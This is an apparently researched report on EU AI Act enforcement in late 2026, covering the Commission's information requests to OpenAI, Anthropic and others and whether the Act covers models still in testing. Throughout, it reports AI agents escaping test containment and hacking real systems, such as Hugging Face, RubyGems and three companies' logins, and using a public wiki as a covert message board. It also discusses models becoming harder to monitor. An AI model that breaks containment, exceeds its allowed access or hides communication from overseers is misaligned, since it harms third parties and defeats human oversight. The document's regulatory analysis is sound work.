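A Commission spokesman had confirmed the information requests to AI companies by 26 August, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex. Some later accounts start on 1 September. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, a Spanish blog post by TIC's en la Web (2026), dates the confirmation to the Commission's midday briefing that day.

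The spokesman told MLex that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the Commission gave the same figure at the 1 September briefing. The Commission did not name any of the companies.

Euractiv applied the figure of 30 only to questions about copyright, while MLex and AFP applied it to all the requests. According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties under Article 55. The figure therefore probably covers every recipient, including a smaller group that also had to answer questions about safety. The Commission has not disclosed the size of that group.

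### What the Commission asked

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the requests had two strands, one about safety and security and the other mainly about copyright and transparency. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes his description from Agence Europe.

#### Copyright and training data

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had reported earlier that many developers had published only a sketchy summary or none.

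Missing summaries are among the easiest breaches to spot, because the summaries have to be public and officials can check for them without testing a model or reading internal files. Officials also need to know when a developer first offered each model in the EU, because older models have until August 2027 to comply.

#### Safety and security

On 9 October Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics, Constantin reported. Virkkunen had described much of their content to Euractiv in August:

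- **Security:** whether models run in environments they can't break out of, and how developers protect the models and the physical infrastructure from theft by people or by AI.
- **External evaluation:** how much access outside evaluators get, and what developers do with safety recommendations from outsiders.
- **Monitoring of use:** how developers keep track of what people do with a model after its public release.

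An AI agent could steal a model's weights by, for instance, escaping its test environment and copying them to a computer outside the company.

Officials would learn little about the July incidents from answers on public use, because the incidents happened during the companies' own tests. The questions about security and outside evaluators were more relevant. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents directly.

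#### Why some developers received no request

Not every provider received a request in August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some providers for months. Agence Europe reported, citing Cornelißen, that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet talking to the office informally.

So a request in August didn't necessarily mean that the office suspected a company, and a company that didn't get one hadn't necessarily satisfied the office. The approach saves work for a small staff and gives companies a reason to cooperate early. But the fines for incomplete or misleading answers apply to formal requests, so the office has less protection against poor answers in informal talks.

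Formal requests can also take time to enforce. Euractiv reported that if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a new request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

### Incident reports and talk of recalls in September

The Commission had been considering a formal response to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic since before its powers began. On 31 July one official told reporters that the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally", according to a news report carried by Euronext.

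More incidents became public in September. Cornelißen's timeline records that on 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki from the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. On 7 September the Commission confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. On 11 September researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language.

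At the Commission's daily briefing the same day, a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the AI Act was no longer just a set of rules on paper. Regnier said the Commission could evaluate models, demand that companies reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

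Regnier was describing the Commission's powers, not announcing plans to recall a particular model. Cornelißen still considered the statement significant, because the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents. A recall would have been of limited use against the Hugging Face attack, because customers had no copies of the unreleased prototype involved.

Regnier would not say when OpenAI had filed its report on the wiki incident, so outsiders can't judge whether the company reported on time. The Next Web had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks before the company confirmed it. Regnier said only that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned.

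By 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. In the spring, the Commission had no access to Mythos. ENISA's tests are not a formal evaluation by the AI Office under Article 92, but the results could help the office decide which models to examine.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

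The Commission named the first recipients of its requests on 9 October, when dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported an interview in which Virkkunen said the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. A fuller version of the interview in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that several Chinese companies, which she did not name, had also received binding requests.

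Virkkunen suggested in the same interview that some of the industry's warnings about its own technology might be marketing, but added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) dates the requests to both companies to 14 October. The first requests must have been sent earlier, because Virkkunen discussed them on 9 October. On 14 October, Virkkunen mentioned the requests in a speech in Dublin without naming any company, and Euronews published its report on OpenAI and Anthropic.

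The AI Office sent the two companies their first requests between 24 August and 9 October, but the exact dates are unclear. Virkkunen's remarks to the panel suggest that the companies could have been among the recipients in August, because the first requests went to developers of the most advanced models. Agence Europe's report suggests a later date, because both companies were already in contact with the office.

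#### Why the office sent them

According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission has confirmed sending the requests and described what they cover, but it doesn't appear to have publicly confirmed this reason for sending them. The account is plausible because the office prefers to start with informal talks.

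Euronews described the Commission as "investigating" the two companies, while AFP had called the August requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Both descriptions can be correct, because officials were gathering evidence about the companies' conduct but the Commission had not opened the formal proceedings it needs before it can impose a fine.

#### A second round of questions

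The European Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information and published a summary of its questions on 25 November. The questions covered every instance in which the companies' models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new advanced models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk's summary of an article by Maximilian Henning in Rapporteur.

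At a briefing on 25 November, Regnier said that each company had received two requests and answered both, and that the second replies had arrived the day before. The second requests were therefore follow-up questions, not reminders to companies that had ignored the first. In *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*, the Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026) also reports that Regnier refused to say how many incidents there had been.

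The AI Office asked about every breach of containment, including those that didn't make headlines. If the companies answered fully, it may now know about incidents that the public does not. Officials can also compare the answers with the incident reports each company filed, and could find events that a company should have reported but didn't.

### The Scientific Panel's autumn meetings

Some of the follow-up questions came from the Scientific Panel. The European Commission said the panel's special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October covered recent loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor advanced models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop more capable AI.

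Monitoring matters for enforcement because some of the evidence about an incident may come from the models' written reasoning, as it did in the Hugging Face case. If newer models reveal less of their reasoning in writing, it will be harder for companies to notice a dangerous plan and for officials to establish afterwards what happened.

The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, the first time its members met in person. In the morning the AI Office told them about its first enforcement actions and where it needed scientific advice, and invited them to suggest topics for future work. In the afternoon they discussed what the panel should work on first in these areas:

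- methods for evaluating models
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

Five months after their appointment, the experts were still planning much of their work. The Commission had not announced a qualified alert from the panel by early December. An alert about the July incidents would have added little, since the office already knew about them. An alert would be more useful for a risk that officials had overlooked.

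On 16 November, the office also reported on its enforcement to the Advisory Forum, the larger body of outside advisers. According to Uuk, the meeting included an overview of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

### The position in early December

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could open them that month, though the decision might slip to January. But a Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This was the position on 6 December, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

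The public record under the AI Act at that point was as follows:

| Action | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Requests for information | Sent to more than 30 companies, including two each to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Replies | OpenAI and Anthropic answered both requests; the Commission has given no figures for other companies |
| Model evaluations by the AI Office | None announced |
| Formal proceedings | None opened; Bloomberg expects a decision on OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January |
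| Orders to change, restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fines | None |

The evidence that the AI Office has not carried out an evaluation or taken a binding measure is strongest for OpenAI and Anthropic, because the spokesperson's statement rules out both for those companies. For other developers, the only evidence is the lack of any announcement. The law doesn't specifically require the Commission to publish each step in a case about a model, so the office could be further along with another company than the public knows.

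The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* shows that the procedural rules have been in force since August, so a lack of rules doesn't explain why there have been no evaluations. More likely, the office wanted to read the companies' answers first and has few people who can test advanced models.

#### Deepfakes and illicit imagery

The Commission had announced action under the AI Act on only one of the three targets in the July headlines, hacking. It had announced no case about unlabelled deepfakes or missing machine-readable marks. This is unsurprising, because the grace period for marks had only just ended and deepfake labels are mostly the responsibility of national authorities.

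The Commission used the Digital Services Act to question Apple, Google and Meta about undressing apps, so those questions don't count as enforcement of the AI Act.

#### Developers outside the West

The requests to Chinese companies show that the office did not limit itself to American and European developers. But the Commission has not said which companies it contacted, what it asked each one or whether they replied. It has announced no further steps against any of them.

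Developers' replies will matter more than the AI Office's requests, because a developer with no staff or assets in the EU has less reason to answer than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

### Whether the office was prompt or slow

The main evidence that the office has been prompt comes from its first month. It sent more than 30 requests within 22 days, during Brussels' summer break, and followed up with the two companies whose models had caused the most concern. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). On this view, the Commission should use the steps already in the law and doesn't need to write new rules after each incident.

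The office's pace also compares well with enforcement of the Digital Services Act, where the first formal case took about four months. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December, the AI Act's first case will have taken only slightly longer, with a less experienced team. Asking questions before making accusations also gives the Commission a better chance of defending its decisions in court.

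In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called for the Commission to follow up its requests for information with every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two MEPs and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. Uuk reports that they also argued the EU needs the capacity to verify what developers declare about themselves, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations.

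That argument is more convincing than a complaint about the lack of fines, because a fine within four months would be unusually quick. The office can test a model with systemic risk without first suspecting a breach. Yet in November, four months after OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins, the Commission was still asking them how often their models had escaped. Both companies had answered in writing, but the Commission had announced no evaluation of its own to check their answers against.

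The criticism that the office is opaque is also partly justified. TIC's en la Web complained that businesses can't tell whether the model they rely on has attracted the regulator's attention. According to the blog, the Commission explained that it has only made simple requests for information. The Commission has good reason to be cautious, since naming every recipient could make companies look guilty when officials have only asked for a missing document.

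The Commission could disclose more without naming anyone. It could publish how many companies had replied, how many had missed their deadlines and how many incidents developers had reported. The summary of its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic shows that it can explain what it is examining without revealing business secrets. Meta's models also hacked real systems during tests, but the Commission has not said publicly whether it has asked Meta about this.

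## Whether the AI Act covers models that are still being tested

The best-known AI incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing their models, and the AI Act excludes testing done before a model reaches the market. One of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. If the exclusion applies to that test, the Commission may be unable to fine OpenAI for what the prototype did.

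The answer also matters to other developers. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). The model had found information online and guessed login credentials, apparently treating the companies as part of the exercise.

### The argument that the office has no power

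Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The argument has four steps:

1. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before a company places them on the market or puts them into service.
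2. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A company that keeps a model to itself has supplied it to nobody.
3. Article 2(1) covers companies that put AI systems into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point.
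4. Article 55 binds providers, and a company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market. Until then it has no duty under that article to assess the model's risks or report incidents.

Anselm Küsters of the think tank CEP applies this reasoning in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* and concludes that the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because the model was unreleased and the test was internal.

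Scannell also called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped. The Act's definition supports this view. A company puts a system into service by supplying it for its intended purpose, either to a deployer or for its own use in the EU. When an agent breaks out of a test, nobody is supplying it, and breaking out is not its intended purpose.

Article 2(6) separately excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exclusion is less useful to an AI company, because a model that also writes code for the company's products has more than one purpose, and the Act's preamble treats research aimed at products separately from scientific research. OpenAI could still try to rely on Article 2(6) for a prototype it never meant to sell.

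### How the Commission can answer

#### Testing in real-world conditions

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Testing a driverless car on public roads would be an example.

The exception doesn't fit the OpenAI case well, because the company meant its agents to stay in an isolated environment. It fits Anthropic's case slightly better, because its models were online without the company realising it. A court would have to decide whether the exception depends on what the developer planned or on the actual conditions of the test. The definition also mentions only AI systems, so the Commission would have to show that the agents were systems and not just models.

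#### A company's own use of a model

The EU AI Act can cover a model that a company hasn't sold. If a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market under *Recital 97*, a numbered paragraph in the Act's preamble.

The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Similarly, the Commission's 2025 guidelines list using a model in internal processes that are essential for a product or service as an example of placing it on the market, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*.

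Both sides can quote Recital 97, because it also excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. A recital cannot override an article, so the recital's "always" does not cancel Article 2(8).

#### Duties that begin before release

Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development, and the Commission's guidelines count a model's lifecycle from "the start of the large pre-training run", according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, usually months before release. The duty to notify the Commission about a powerful model can also arise before training ends.

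Suppose a company begins pre-training in January, tests the model in May and releases it in September. If an agent escapes in May, the Commission can argue after September that the company failed to manage the risks of a model it has since placed on the market. If the company abandons the model in June, this argument is much weaker, because the company never becomes the model's provider.

However, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, and neither are its guidelines on transparency.

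#### Promises under the code of practice

The code's safety chapter, which both companies signed, is more explicit than the Act. The chapter's incident-reporting commitments apply across a model's whole lifecycle, as act legal explains, and signatories promise to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether the companies are keeping these promises. That would be a practical start, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act to activities that the Act excludes.

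#### Models that were already available

One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, appears to have been on the market already. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the attackers as agents built on Sol and "a powerful, unreleased model", which implies that Sol had been released. Küsters's analysis covers only the unreleased model, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI had duties because of Sol.

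For Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, the Commission would need to compare the date of each test with the date the model first became available in the EU.

### What the Commission has said

The Commission told Soares in September that developers' duties apply across a model's whole lifecycle, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". In October an unnamed official described a narrower policy to Euronews. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, according to Bot Mutiny, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack also affected customers in the EU.

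The two statements are compatible if companies have duties during testing but the office acts only when something goes wrong outside the test. The legal basis for that distinction is unclear. The Act mentions a significant impact on the EU market in its definition of systemic risk, which helps determine which dangers a provider must manage. Whom the law covers is determined by Article 2. The comparison with a virus explains why regulators should be able to act, but it doesn't identify the article that allows them to.

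Bloomberg's December report on possible formal proceedings contains a more promising argument. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then accuse the company of poor risk management during development, without having to argue that an escaping agent had entered the market. It would still need to connect that failure to a model the Act covers.

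The same dispute affects incident reports. OpenAI did not file one on the RubyGems attack. Soares says the Act required it to, but on Scannell's reading, the Act required a report only if the attack involved a model already on the market.

### What legal research concludes about internal use

Before the incidents, researchers were studying the closely related question of whether the Act covers models that companies use internally but don't release. OpenAI, for instance, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public.

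The most detailed analysis is *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) by Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risks. Pistillo calls the matter an open question but argues that the Act covers most internal use. His main argument relies on Recital 97, under which a company that puts an AI system into service counts as having placed the model inside it on the market. A model needs tools, permissions and computing power to do useful work inside a company, and giving it these normally makes it part of an AI system.

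Pistillo adds that excluding internal general-purpose models would produce an odd result, because the Act would then cover less capable internal systems but not the models most likely to pose systemic risks. This is a good argument about the law's purpose but a less convincing one about its wording, since lawmakers left "putting into service" out of the rule on models.

The paper defines scientific research by borrowing from the EU's chemicals law, which separates small-scale laboratory work under controlled conditions from research to develop products. On this view, training a small model to study deception would be scientific research, but using a model to improve the training of its commercial successors would not. Pistillo acknowledges that size is an imperfect guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but purely scientific.

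The paper is less useful to the Commission in dealing with the summer's incidents than its conclusion on internal use might suggest, because Pistillo accepts that Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a company starts using a model. Pistillo also warns against confusing whether the Act covers an internal model at all with what a company must do before releasing a model that the Act does cover.

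*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) similarly finds that the Act appears to cover internal use, with a narrow exception for scientific research. Kwon and Casper are more concerned about what regulators can see. Companies must send detailed model reports when they place a model on the market, but for internal models the main document is a general safety framework. Customers and outside researchers can't report problems with a model they have never used. Even if the Commission wins the argument about scope, it may not know which internal models to ask about.

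### How the law applies in three cases

#### A released model escapes from a test

The Commission has the better argument here. Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model is on the market, and this model is already there.

A company could reply that it tested a different version. OpenAI weakened the safeguards on both models before the Hugging Face test, and customers could not buy GPT-5.6 Sol in that form. But removing safeguards doesn't obviously create a new model, and the code recommends testing versions with few safeguards. If the law didn't cover those versions, developers would have no duties under it during some of their most dangerous experiments. A court would have to decide whether the altered version was still the model on the market.

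#### An unreleased model stays inside the company

Whether the AI Act applies depends on what the company does with the model. If staff only train and test it, the Act's text supports Scannell's position, because Article 2(8) excludes the testing and the model doesn't yet meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model.

The Commission's position is stronger if the company uses the model in its own work. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. A model that writes much of the code behind a commercial chatbot could well be essential for providing that service.

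Another difficulty is that the Act covers a company's own use of a system "in the Union", so use only by engineers in San Francisco may not count. But Pistillo points out that the Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, for example when a company shares a model's research results with its European staff.

A court would need to know whether anyone used OpenAI's prototype for ordinary work before the attack. If OpenAI only tested it, the prototype is the Commission's weakest case.

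#### A company tests a later version of a model on the market

The Commission's guidelines suggest that the Act covers models still being tested. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), all further development by the original provider, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. A company therefore can't escape its duties by fine-tuning its model and renaming it.

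This works only if the new version comes from the same large pre-training run. A successor trained from scratch is a new model, and the company can again rely on the exclusion for testing. The AI Office could ask OpenAI whether its prototype shared a pre-training run with a product already on sale. If so, the Commission could argue that the prototype was a version of a model it already supervised.

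The text moderately supports the Commission here. The Act doesn't define when two versions are the same model, so a court would have to decide whether to accept the guidelines' answer.

#### The problem of timing

Even if the Act covers the models, the Commission may struggle to fine anyone for the incidents themselves. The break-ins took place before its power to fine model providers began on 2 August, and EU law generally forbids punishing conduct with a penalty that did not apply at the time. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company's risk management remained inadequate after 2 August.

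The companies may still be liable under other laws. A non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny, and OpenAI calls the case meritless. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, mentioned the Product Liability Directive to Soares. This EU law gives manufacturers a defence if a product got out of their hands without their consent. Gori questioned whether that defence should be enough for an AI developer, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent the escape.

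### Proposals to close the gap

Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report serious incidents that happen during tests, whether through the code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate reporting system. There is a precedent in aviation, where independent investigators examine crashes on test flights as well as commercial ones. Brando Benifei, who believes the Commission already has the powers it needs, told Soares that Europe should have clearer rules with deterrent fines but should not ban research.

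These calls for clearer rules don't include drafted amendments. The Commission doesn't see a need for new safeguards. In September a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security.

Guidance would be the quickest solution, but it can't create a binding duty where the Act excludes one. Lawmakers could instead follow California, whose law on advanced AI explicitly covers internal use. Kwon and Casper note that the California law leaves important terms such as "extensively" undefined, so companies there can also dispute when their duties begin. The EU could avoid that problem by making Article 55 apply from the start of pre-training to any model expected to pass the computing threshold. But that rule would cover experiments in California on models that no European had ever used, so it would be hard to enforce and would probably worsen the dispute with Washington.
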